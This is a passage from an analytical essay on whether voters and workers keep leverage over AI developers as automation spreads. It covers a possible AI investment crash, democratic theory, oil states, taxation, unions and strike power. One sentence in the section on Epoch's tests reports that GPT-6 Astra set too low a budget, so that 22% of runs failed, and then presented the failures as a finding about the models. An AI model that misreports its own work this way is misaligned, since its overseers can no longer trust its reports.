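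Hall expects anger if AI works well enough to replace people while the economy grows, whereas Remmelt expects it if AI fails to earn back what investors put in. A crash might also raise unemployment by two points, but voters would have reason to blame a bubble rather than automation, so the crash wouldn't meet the second half of Hall's condition.

Remmelt has been unsure how likely a crash is. In comments under *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, he said he had cut his estimate to 40% and then raised it to 60% by March 2025. A month later he thought the bubble would most likely burst by 2027. Part of his reasoning was that models had stopped improving much, which turned out to be wrong.

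The financial exposure he worried about has grown. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers, the large technology firms that run the biggest data centers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. The Bank also estimates that their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, and thinks these could come under strain if investors come to expect less revenue from AI.

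These figures show how much the industry has at stake, but they aren't evidence that a crash is coming, and they describe hyperscalers more than developers. Google is both, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and can cut research spending faster than a data center's owner can cut its debt. The public's part in this exposure is harder to measure. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, listed weaker public trust among the things that could make AI investment a danger to the financial system. If he is right, the industry's debts add to the damage that a boycott or a hostile election could do.

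In the earlier Nash example, the developer got 65 and the public 35. Suppose a crash cuts the total from 100 to 60 and the developer's fallback from 40 to 10, the same as the public's. Each side then gets 30. The public's share rises from 35% to 50%, but the amount it receives falls because there is less to divide. A crash would therefore be a better time to win safety rules or limits on data collection than to win money.

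A rich backer could undo even that by guaranteeing the developer 40 whatever the public does, which would change the split to 45 for the developer and 15 for the public. Commenters on Remmelt's post pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic in this way, or that larger companies could buy the developers that failed. A government rescue would be different, because voters could demand conditions in return for their money. Developers can't count on a government rescue, though, because the Bank of England notes that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to future shocks.

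Another commenter argued that a crash would leave too many data centers competing for too few customers, which would make computing power cheap for the companies that survived. Remmelt conceded that he had forgotten this. He added that researchers freed from the pressure to release products might then invent better kinds of model. He wrote that a crash is "by itself not enough" to deter the companies.

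He also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. The pressure would then have to come from groups with other complaints, such as artists, privacy campaigners and families targeted by deepfakes. They might win rules on copyright or privacy while the public lost interest in controlling more capable systems. A crash after years of visible progress might not discredit the technology as much, but it would leave developers with products that customers still wanted.

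### Whether anger outruns automation

People who expect leverage to peak soon can reply to Hall that the layoffs that make people angry also show that employers can manage without them, so the anger becomes easier to ignore as it grows. Hall quotes a similar remark by Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, who said that AI reduces the economic power of humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters and increases that of vocationally trained workers. Hall doubts that anyone can predict the losers so precisely, because complex office jobs combine many tasks and may be harder to automate fully than some simpler work. But the reply doesn't depend on which workers lose out.

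The strength of this argument depends on how many of the remaining workers AI could replace by the time unemployment rises. Suppose that developers' dependence starts at 0.60 and falls in proportion to the share of workers AI can replace. If AI can replace only the 2% who have lost their jobs, dependence falls to 0.588. Capacity to act then needs to rise only from 0.10 to about 0.102 to keep leverage unchanged, and Stigler's observation suggests that it would rise by much more. But employers may keep workers they could already do without. If AI could also replace another 30% of the workforce, dependence would fall to 0.408 and capacity would have to reach 0.147, even though unemployment would be the same as in the first case.

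Hall and his critics could therefore agree that mass layoffs would cause a backlash and still disagree about whether it would come in time. That depends on whether people organize faster than developers and employers learn to do without them. In 2026 voters mobilized against data centers before AI had visibly raised unemployment, which favors the later peak. Hall's closest precedent for growth combined with displacement, the Industrial Revolution, is less encouraging because the political response took most of a century.

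Hall wants people to prepare before the layoffs come. He wants developers and governments to measure job losses now, and researchers to test policies such as profit-sharing that starts only after automation has displaced workers, because a government in a crisis uses whatever ideas are already available. He thinks there may be only "a couple of years" for this work, and less if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

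## The case that votes and law will outlast the need for human work

An AI developer that had automated all its own work would still need a state to enforce its contracts, protect its data centers and let it sell its products. If voters control that state, they can tax or restrict the developer whether or not anyone needs their labor. On this view, the public loses its leverage only if governments stop answering to voters.

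*Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib, makes the fullest argument that governments would keep answering to people whose work is no longer needed. It compares today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrialization put pressure on wages and concentrated capital. In Goldstein and Salib's view, he wrongly predicted a crisis because he overlooked how markets and voters would respond. Democracies built welfare states, and the United States broke up Standard Oil. But workers won those responses while factories still needed their labor, which weakens the comparison.

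### How voters would keep control

Goldstein and Salib argue that voters don't want to starve, and that if AI displaced most workers, the people demanding redistribution would be a majority. Taxes on AI would give them money to spend, so companies would keep making what they wanted to buy. That answers one fear of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect an AI-run economy to drift away from human preferences.

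They also draw on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behavior by how many supporters they need to stay in office. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping power. If he needs the support of 1,000 officers and officials, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 50 million votes, he can give each voter only $20, and he will win more support by spending the money on hospitals and roads that everyone can use. This reasoning holds whether or not the voters have jobs. But the theory takes the number of necessary supporters as given. It also implies that a leader does better with fewer of them, which explains why one might try to shrink the electorate.

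Many pessimists compare a state funded by AI to an oil state. Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison, citing the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea of the rentier state. Beblawi reserved the term for states that live mainly on rents from abroad, and wrote that "the existence of an internal rent, even substantial, is not sufficient". A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and needs only a few people to pump and sell it, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners to keep producing and to pay their taxes. If they refused, the government would lose revenue, as it does when workers strike today.

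That makes the state depend on owners, who may be very few. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would spread ownership, because people with money can buy shares. But this assumes that voters already have the power to get the money. In the extreme case where a single private company owns all AI labor, they argue that a majority could easily vote to expropriate it or regulate it heavily. Whether that vote has any effect depends on judges, tax officials and police enforcing it against the richest company in the country.

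Commenters on the online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* debated that point. The essay argues, much as Borretti does, that people who don't control advanced AI will have no leverage over those who do. One commenter replied that capitalists are in the same position as voters, because almost everything an owner has is a legal title and the expectation that the police will defend it. In the commenter's view, machines that reliably follow orders would strengthen whoever has legal authority over them, and in a democracy the elected government has authority over the army and the tax office. The commenter also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labor receives 60% of income rather than none.

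Another participant answered that these institutions depend on mutual need, and that without it they might last for a while "out of inertia". The first commenter conceded that a state with an automated army would need stronger formal checks, because it would have less to fear from revolt or disobedience.

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* only partly supports the view that votes will outlast the need for human work, since he accepts that power could concentrate in a small group of officials, executives and owners. He thinks citizens could reduce the problem if each had an AI system that represented their political interests. Goldstein and Salib warn that if AI systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They would therefore deny the vote to systems that simply follow a human's orders, or cap the share of votes that AI systems could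 hold.

### Influence before AI

A different kind of skeptic thinks ordinary citizens had little influence to lose. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the government then did. After controlling for the views of affluent Americans and organized interest groups, it found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that average citizens often get what they want because the rich want it too. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens has answered that people who win only by coincidence have no influence of their own. The two groups could also stop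 agreeing if most people came to live on taxes paid by AI owners.

Both sides of this dispute studied an economy that needed human workers. If Gilens and Page are right, Americans had little say over disputed policies even when their work was needed, so losing their economic usefulness would reduce their influence less than the pessimists suppose. But the study measured changes in policy, so it could not capture the programs that politicians never tried to cut because they feared the voters.

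### Why elites shared the vote

The best-known theory of why elites extended the vote is that doing so solved a commitment problem. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, model a contest between a rich elite that sets taxes and a poor majority that can sometimes revolt. The elite can promise to share its wealth while a revolt is likely, but everyone knows it will stop sharing once the danger passes, so the poor reject the promise. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because voters will still set taxes when a revolt is unlikely.

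Suppose, using invented numbers, that a revolt would leave the poor with an average of 30 a year, after accounting for the destruction. The elite offers them 50 in any year when a revolt is possible, but that is only one year in four, and it pays nothing in the others. The offer averages 12.5 a year, so the poor do better by revolting. If they could vote themselves 35 every year, they would accept, and the elite would rather pay that than risk losing everything.

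Now suppose that surveillance makes revolt impossible. The poor still have their votes and still receive 35. To stop paying, the elite would need a coup, and they would lose money on it if the coup and the repression after it cost the equivalent of 50 a year. If automated police and soldiers cut that cost to 20, ending elections would save the elite 15 a year. A coup would also save them money if its cost stayed at 50 but voters who had lost their wages raised the transfer to 60. So in this model the vote can survive after the threat of revolt that created it is gone, but only while a coup would cost the elite more than the transfer does.

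Goldstein and Salib rely on the first part of this argument and say it is hard to know whether the threat of revolt will fade. New technology might put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach, or AI agents might make demands of their own. Neither possibility should reassure voters much, since weapons that let ordinary people threaten a government would also endanger everyone else.

The evidence for the theory is reasonably good in Britain. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) compares the locations of the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm laborers smashed threshing machines, with the results of the 1831 election. Places near the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favored reform, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. Machines were displacing the rioters, who had more effect by frightening property owners than by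 withholding labor. But the act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm laborers did not get it until 1884.

Other scholars attribute the extension of the vote less to fear than to calculation. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that many British elites wanted politicians to stop buying votes with favors and start paying for public goods such as clean water in the growing cities. A larger electorate made favors too expensive. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, examined suffrage extensions around the world and concluded that poorer men mostly had to fight for the vote, whereas women more often gained it because parties were competing for support. If party competition keeps the vote in place, automation threatens it less, because parties need votes whether or not the voters have jobs.

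These theories explain how people got the vote, but people may keep it for other reasons. Two cases suggest that a group's political power need not match its economic usefulness. Retired Americans produce little that employers need, and many live largely on public transfers, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Black farm workers in the American South were essential to the cotton economy, yet Southern states took away their votes. In *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* (1955), Woodward reports that the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

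So economic usefulness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for political power. The pensioners are weaker evidence than they seem, because working people support them and expect to retire too. Nobody knows how a democracy would work if most of its citizens lived on government transfers. Louisiana shows that a state can keep its elections and courts and still remove a large group of voters from the rolls within eight years, if neither the majority nor the national government defends them.

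People can also keep formal power on paper after losing it in practice. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud pointed to kings who began with absolute authority and ended as figureheads. They kept their titles, but other people had learned to run their countries without them. The same could happen to voters if elections continued but officials ignored the results. We can't judge from history how likely that is, because mass suffrage and industrial work spread at roughly the same time. *Is democracy a fad?* notes that states had existed for about five thousand years before it became common for people to choose their leaders.

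### What oil did to democracies

Oil states are the closest test because their governments can pay their bills without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after controlling for income and several other differences. For a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the estimated loss was about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. He found support for three explanations: oil governments bought off demands for democracy with low taxes and high spending, they built up their security forces, and their people were slower to move into the industrial and service jobs in which workers organize.

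Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons may confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. A country may have been autocratic long before it produced oil, and a country with little other industry will look dependent on oil. They instead compared each country with its own past, using records that went back as far as 1800. Countries that came to rely more on oil and minerals did not tend to become more authoritarian, and many of their tests suggested that they became slightly less so.

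Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalyzed those data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did obstruct democracy from about 1980 onwards. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalized their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. If they are right, the danger comes when the income reaches a ruler who doesn't have to face voters. This complicates Goldstein and Salib's reassurance that a majority could seize an AI monopoly. A seizure would give the government direct ownership of its main source of income, which the two say sets the Gulf states apart. The seizure would be safe only if elections kept working afterwards.

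Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, helped by the institutions it already had. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who says the country had been a stable democracy since 1905. It also cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly high levels of democracy escaped the harm. The United States, Britain and most other rich democracies would also enter the AI transition with fairly high levels of democracy. But Norway differs from a fully automated economy, because its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and most Norwegians have jobs that somebody needs done. Its experience shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not that one can survive when workers are no longer needed.

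An early start does not guarantee success either. Venezuela was already a large oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958, and it held competitive elections for four decades before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled its checks on presidential power.

Autocracies with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned a little over $8,000 a head from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear losing power, which supports the view that leaders respond to threats as well as to revenue. Elections regularly create that threat without violence, provided that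 governments leave office when they lose.

### Taxes after wages

Governments in rich countries still depend heavily on taxing workers. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what could replace this revenue if machines could do essentially all paid work, and they set out two stages. The last column below adds to their account what each stage would mean for the state's dependence on workers.

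| Economy | Main tax | Supporting taxes | Whose money the state relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Wages | Consumption, capital | Most working adults |
| People no longer earn much from work | Consumption | Capital | People with wealth to spend |
| AI systems produce most value and use much of it themselves | Capital | None | Owners of AI, or the AI systems |

The first change follows from simple arithmetic. In their model, workers receive a fixed share of output, written 1 − α, where α is the share that goes to capital. A tax on wages at rate τ therefore raises

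tax revenue ÷ output = τ × (1 − α)

With a labor share of 60%, a 40% tax on labor income raises 24% of output. If the labor share falls to 10%, the same tax raises 4%. Even a 100% tax could raise no more than 10%, and hardly anyone would work under it.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely on taxing consumption. A constant tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a tax on their wages plus a tax on the wealth they already hold, so when wages disappear it still raises money from the wealthy as they spend. Everybody would go on paying the tax, but the net revenue would come from people who spend more than the state gives them. If the government gives a citizen $1,000 and collects $200 of it in sales tax, it has still spent a net $800. Most citizens would therefore lose their fiscal importance at this stage.

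At the second stage, AI systems spend much of what they produce on more chips, power and machines. Humans don't consume these, so a sales tax doesn't cover them, and the government has to tax AI capital directly. Taxing more now leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4%. On $100 trillion of AI capital, a 4% tax would raise $4 trillion a year.

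The closer a country came to this stage, the more its government would rely on a few large taxpayers. If three developers supplied 60% of revenue in equal parts, losing one would cost the state a fifth of its revenue, and no group of citizens could threaten a comparable loss. Dorrell warns that such a government may become more responsive to a narrow set of corporate interests, and that it can't tax mobile capital too heavily without driving it away. The developers would have good reason to use this leverage. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that heavy spending on fixed assets has already strengthened the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, meaning control over its own regulators.

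Voters would push the other way, because the same money would fund their incomes. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called in May for new taxes on wealth and data centers so that Americans would share in the gains from AI. A government that needs both the developers' taxes and the voters' support might tax developers heavily and otherwise leave them alone. The public would then have an income but little say over how companies built and tested their models.

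### How long institutions could hold

Drago and Laine accept that good institutions matter, but argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutional solutions alone won't be stable. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* gives a reason, arguing that parties, courts and civil society protect democracy but draw their strength from citizens' ability to punish rulers who ignore them. The historical evidence supports a weaker claim, that institutions can protect people the economy doesn't need and fail people it does need, depending largely on whether anyone with force or votes will defend them.

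In a mature democracy, votes and courts could plausibly keep the government responsive for ten to thirty years after taxes on wages cease to be its main source of revenue (the author's estimate). Venezuela's elections remained competitive for about forty years, but its economy still needed workers, so the upper end of the estimate should be lower than that. Louisiana's eight years show how quickly people can lose the vote when nobody enforces their right to it. The estimate assumes that people still staff the police and the army, or that several independent bodies control the machines that replace them. If one leader or agency controlled automated forces alone, votes and courts might not delay the decline in responsiveness. In countries whose courts and elections are already weak, that decline could begin well before wage taxes disappear.

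Changes in the control of force would be the most serious warning. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests asking how many people must cooperate before a government can coerce its citizens. A sharp fall in that number would shorten the estimate of how long votes and law will last more than any change in tax revenue would. A government that stayed in power after losing an election, or defied a court order to benefit a developer, would also show that formal power was failing. A subtler sign would be that majorities kept electing candidates who promised to restrict AI, but the restrictions never took effect.

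Lawmakers might also argue that people who live on public money should not decide how to spend it. For much of the nineteenth century, Britain denied the vote to men who had recently received poor relief, and Parliament abolished that rule only in 1918. If a modern democracy limited the vote to people who had jobs or paid more tax than they received, most of the population could lose it once wages disappeared. The estimate of how long the public will keep its leverage would lengthen if such proposals failed repeatedly, if elections kept removing governments, and if legislatures divided control of automated forces before they were used.

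## When employers can do without workers

Workers in ordinary firms can put pressure on an AI developer only through what their employers buy. They can refuse to use a new system or limit its use, withhold the know-how the firm needs to make it work, or strike and hope that the damage to their employer also reaches its software supplier.

Strikes are the least dependable of these sources of leverage over AI developers. If clerks walk out over pay, their employer's quickest remedy may be to buy more AI, which benefits the developer. The developer loses only if the strike stops work that uses its system, or if the settlement limits what AI the employer may buy. A union can therefore win a large raise from an employer without having any influence on a developer such as OpenAI.

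### What unions have won

American unions have made the most progress on AI in industries where they were already established. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Politico's reporters forced management into arbitration after the newsroom introduced inaccurate AI tools without the union's permission, and management dismantled the tools. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won protections against AI replicas replacing actors who haven't consented. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, the contract requires that AI support workers and not replace them. Management must also notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools.

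These terms govern the workplace. The newsroom in the Politico case lost a set of tools, but none of the agreements covers how a developer trains or tests its models. The ZeniMax agreement comes closest, because the company's owner is a large seller of AI.

Few workers have such contracts. Unions represented about 16.5 million Americans in 2025, the most in 16 years but only 11.2% of workers. Coverage is about 36% in education, training and library jobs, but only 4.4% in computer occupations, where employers have adopted AI fastest, and 1.1% in finance.

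A rough calculation suggests that union contracts could do little to reduce a developer's revenue. Suppose a developer earns 70% of its revenue from employers, employers spend the same on AI for every worker, and unions could halve the spending on the workers they represent. At 11.2% union coverage, the developer would lose 3.9% of its revenue (0.70 × 0.112 × 0.50). It would lose 1.5% if all those employers had the coverage rate of computer occupations, and 0.4% if they had that of finance. The coverage rates are real, while the 70% and 50% figures are assumptions, but they would have to be very wrong for union contracts to seriously threaten a developer's income.

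Contracts could still have a wider effect as models for legislation. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that union-negotiated rules could easily become federal policy if Congress wanted them.

### Slow adoption and know-how

Employers also need cooperation that contracts don't cover. The TUC's *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026) bases its case partly on this. Only one in six British firms is taking up AI. Many workers hide their use of it from their employers because they fear being given more work, and where managers monitor usage, some staff make a show of using it, which the TUC calls "adoption theatre". Managers can't redesign jobs around AI without the people who know where the work goes wrong. Ford, for example, recently rehired veteran engineers after failures in its AI systems.

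Slow adoption gives workers leverage only if they can offer employers something in return for better terms. A union's cooperation is worth better terms to British firms if they are holding back because nobody has worked out how to fit the tools into the job, but not if they are holding back because the tools don't pay. Ford's experience supports the first explanation, at least in one company. The TUC also notes that the Nordic countries, where workers have more say over technology, have some of the highest rates of AI adoption. That fits its argument, though rich countries with good digital services might adopt AI quickly anyway.

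Another weakness of know-how as a bargaining chip is that a worker may be able to sell it only once. A clerk who spends six months correcting an AI system's decisions leaves a record of how she decides, which her employer can keep using after she has gone, so she would do better to bargain before she starts.

IPPR, a British think tank, is more cautious than the TUC. Its *Strike while AI is hot* argues that workers' influence over adoption will help determine who gains from AI, but it calls for "rebuilding" that power and doesn't claim that workers have much of it today. It proposes putting workers on company boards and legally requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it. It also proposes a levy to fund representation and training for all workers, who could spend their share on union membership or legal help.

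The TUC mostly describes employers' dependence, while IPPR wants to increase workers' capacity to act. Both could be right about Britain, where employers may need their staff's help now but most staff have no organized way to withhold it.

### What AI agents can do

How long employers will need that help depends first on what AI can do, which has advanced faster than many forecasters expected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that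 horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

That exceeded a forecast made in January. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes the forecast as a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

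A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a week of somebody's job. METR draws its tasks mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives clear instructions, and scores the results automatically. Its human completion times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an experienced employee would. METR added more open-ended work for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. They did rate the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

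Models do even worse in tests on real office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the criteria for human work, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch has partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time.

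OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar gap in the work of the company's own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So AI could complete real research tasks of a few hours about half the time, while in METR's tests it had the same success rate on tasks of about forty hours.

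The gap widens if users demand more reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, no system could succeed on more than 80% of the total. But the comparison is a good reason not to turn METR's trend directly into a date for automating jobs.

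### From capability to jobs and wages

Firms may take years to use a system that can already do a task. They may also use it without dismissing anyone, and pay may fall while most people still have jobs. Forecasts that seem to conflict often concern different stages of this process.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists about AI capability and employment between October 2025 and February 2026. Amodei's best-known forecast, from a 2025 interview with Axios, is that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models what would make wages collapse, and Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) estimates the probability that they will.

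| Source | Forecast or scenario | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, moderate progress (47% likely) | AI completes five-day coding tasks; robots do basic tasks in homes | 2030 | Models do the coding part about half the time |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress (14% likely) | Labor force participation falls from 62.6% to 59.1% | 2030 | Open; the labor force shrank by 1 million in a year |
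| Amodei | Unemployment reaches 10% to 20% | 2026 to 2030 | Unemployment is 4.0% |
| Korinek and Suh, two scenarios | Machines can do all work and wages collapse | 2028 or 2043 | No collapse |
| Barnett | One-in-three chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive | 2045 | No collapse |

AI passed the coding ability described in the economists' moderate scenario about four years early, but events have not overtaken their employment forecasts. Those forecasts rest largely on an expectation of slow adoption, and several economists pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 55%, with an 80% range from 45.5% to 61%, and they attributed only about half of the fall to AI. Amodei's earliest date has passed without the surge in unemployment he warned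 of, though he could still be right by 2030.

Korinek and Suh take their dates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who in May 2023 expected general AI in 5 to 20 years. The mechanism in their model is more useful than the dates. They divide work into small tasks of varying complexity. People can do all of these tasks, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so those that still need people limit total output, which makes labor valuable.

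That changes once too few tasks need people. Let F be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure capital K and labor L so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. In the simplest version of the model, workers stay scarce only while

F < K / (K + L)

Beyond that point, some people have to compete with machines at the same tasks, and their wage drops to what a machine earns. With four units of capital for each unit of labor, the limit is 80%. The table shows this case, with capital fixed, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and the wage without automation normalized to 1.

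| Tasks that machines can do | Wage | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages more than double before they fall, so workers could be getting record raises shortly before they lose their economic leverage. Investment postpones the fall, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the growth of capital. With nine units of capital for each unit of labor, the limit would be 90%. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but if human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes the scenario with full automation in 20 years, in which wages grow at first but collapse before machines can do everything.

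In another of their scenarios, AI quickly automates office work but leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse, then recover once capital has caught up and made the remaining human work scarce again. Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years after general AI is in wide use, until limits on land and energy outweigh its effect.

### The labor market in late 2026

Few of these effects had reached the labor market by late 2026. Unemployment was lower than a year earlier, and the TUC wrote in July that the predicted "white-collar bloodbath" and large productivity gains had not arrived. Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a poor measure of its effect on jobs, because some companies use AI as a pretext to please investors, according to Axios.

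Hong and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because a person must still check and correct work that meets 65% of the criteria, so an employer hands over a task only when AI meets the whole standard. They expect a much larger economic effect as AI reaches that point on more tasks. Employment could therefore hold steady through years of progress and then fall quickly.

Automation that lowers workers' share of a firm's output can make a strike more effective, if the strike still stops production. When workers receive 60% of output, each $100 of lost output costs them $60 and the owners $40. If the workers' share falls to 40%, the same loss costs them $40 and the owners $60.

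### Strike power before and after job losses

Suppose a call center loses $100,000 a day when nobody answers the phones, and will give in once a strike has cost it $2 million. Its agents can go 30 days without pay. Without AI, the company gives in on day 20. If a chatbot can handle 60% of the calls, the company loses only $40,000 a day and can last 50 days, so the agents run out of money first. The chatbot needs to handle only a third of the calls for the company to last as long as the agents.

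Such a chatbot might be far too poor to replace the agents permanently. Customers who put up with bad service for a month might leave if it went on for a year. The company would therefore keep all 100 agents, but they would have no credible threat to strike. This is Muthoo's distinction between what a party gets during a dispute and what it gets by leaving for good. It also changes the meaning of Epoch's results, because work that meets 65% of the criteria isn't good enough to replace an employee but might be good enough to get through a strike if managers have time to fix the worst mistakes.

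The order reverses when each step of a process depends on all the others. Suppose a warehouse with the same $100,000 daily loss automates nine of its ten steps and keeps 10 of its 100 workers for the last one, handling awkward packages. If those 10 walk out, nothing ships. Each striker now costs the company $10,000 a day, up from $1,000, and savings that would have supported 100 strikers for 30 days can support 10 for 300. The other 90 have lost their jobs and their bargaining power, and the remaining 10 keep theirs only if the company can't quickly train managers or hire contractors to do the work. Dockworkers are the familiar example of such a group.

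The two strikes also affect a developer differently. The call center buys more chatbot service during the dispute. When the warehouse stops, its AI systems sit idle, and a developer that charges by use loses revenue. Workers at the last human steps of a largely automated process may therefore have more direct leverage over developers than office workers have today, though far fewer people will hold those jobs.

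### Office work

Most office work resembles the call center more than the warehouse. An employer can divide claims, emails and reports between people and software, put off the hardest cases, and tolerate some mistakes for a few weeks. Unions are also weak in much office work, and AI is improving fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. Office workers will probably lose most of their leverage over developers between 2027 and 2032 (the author's estimate). They could lose it well before they lose their jobs, since the economists expected employment to change little by 2030.

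The early end of the range applies to employers that already run much of their work through AI. The late end allows for slow adoption and for work that needs judgment or someone who can take responsibility for it.

If an employer used AI to keep running through a long strike by office staff, that would be strong evidence for the early end of the range, even if it took every striker back afterwards. So would a test like Epoch's in which managers accepted most of the AI's work without changes. If Britain's AI adoption rate jumped from one firm in six to more than half, it would mean that employers no longer needed much help getting started. The range should move later if judgment proves much harder to automate than coding, or if unions win clauses that stop employers from using AI to do strikers' work. Such a clause would protect the strike itself, unlike a promise not to lay anyone off.

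### Physical work

Software can't carry a patient or unload a truck, and companies have to build robots one at a time. Korinek and Suh point out that even some movements people find easy, such as walking over uneven ground, take machines a great deal of computation. In the economists' moderate scenario, robots in 2030 can do only basic tasks in homes. The economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks.

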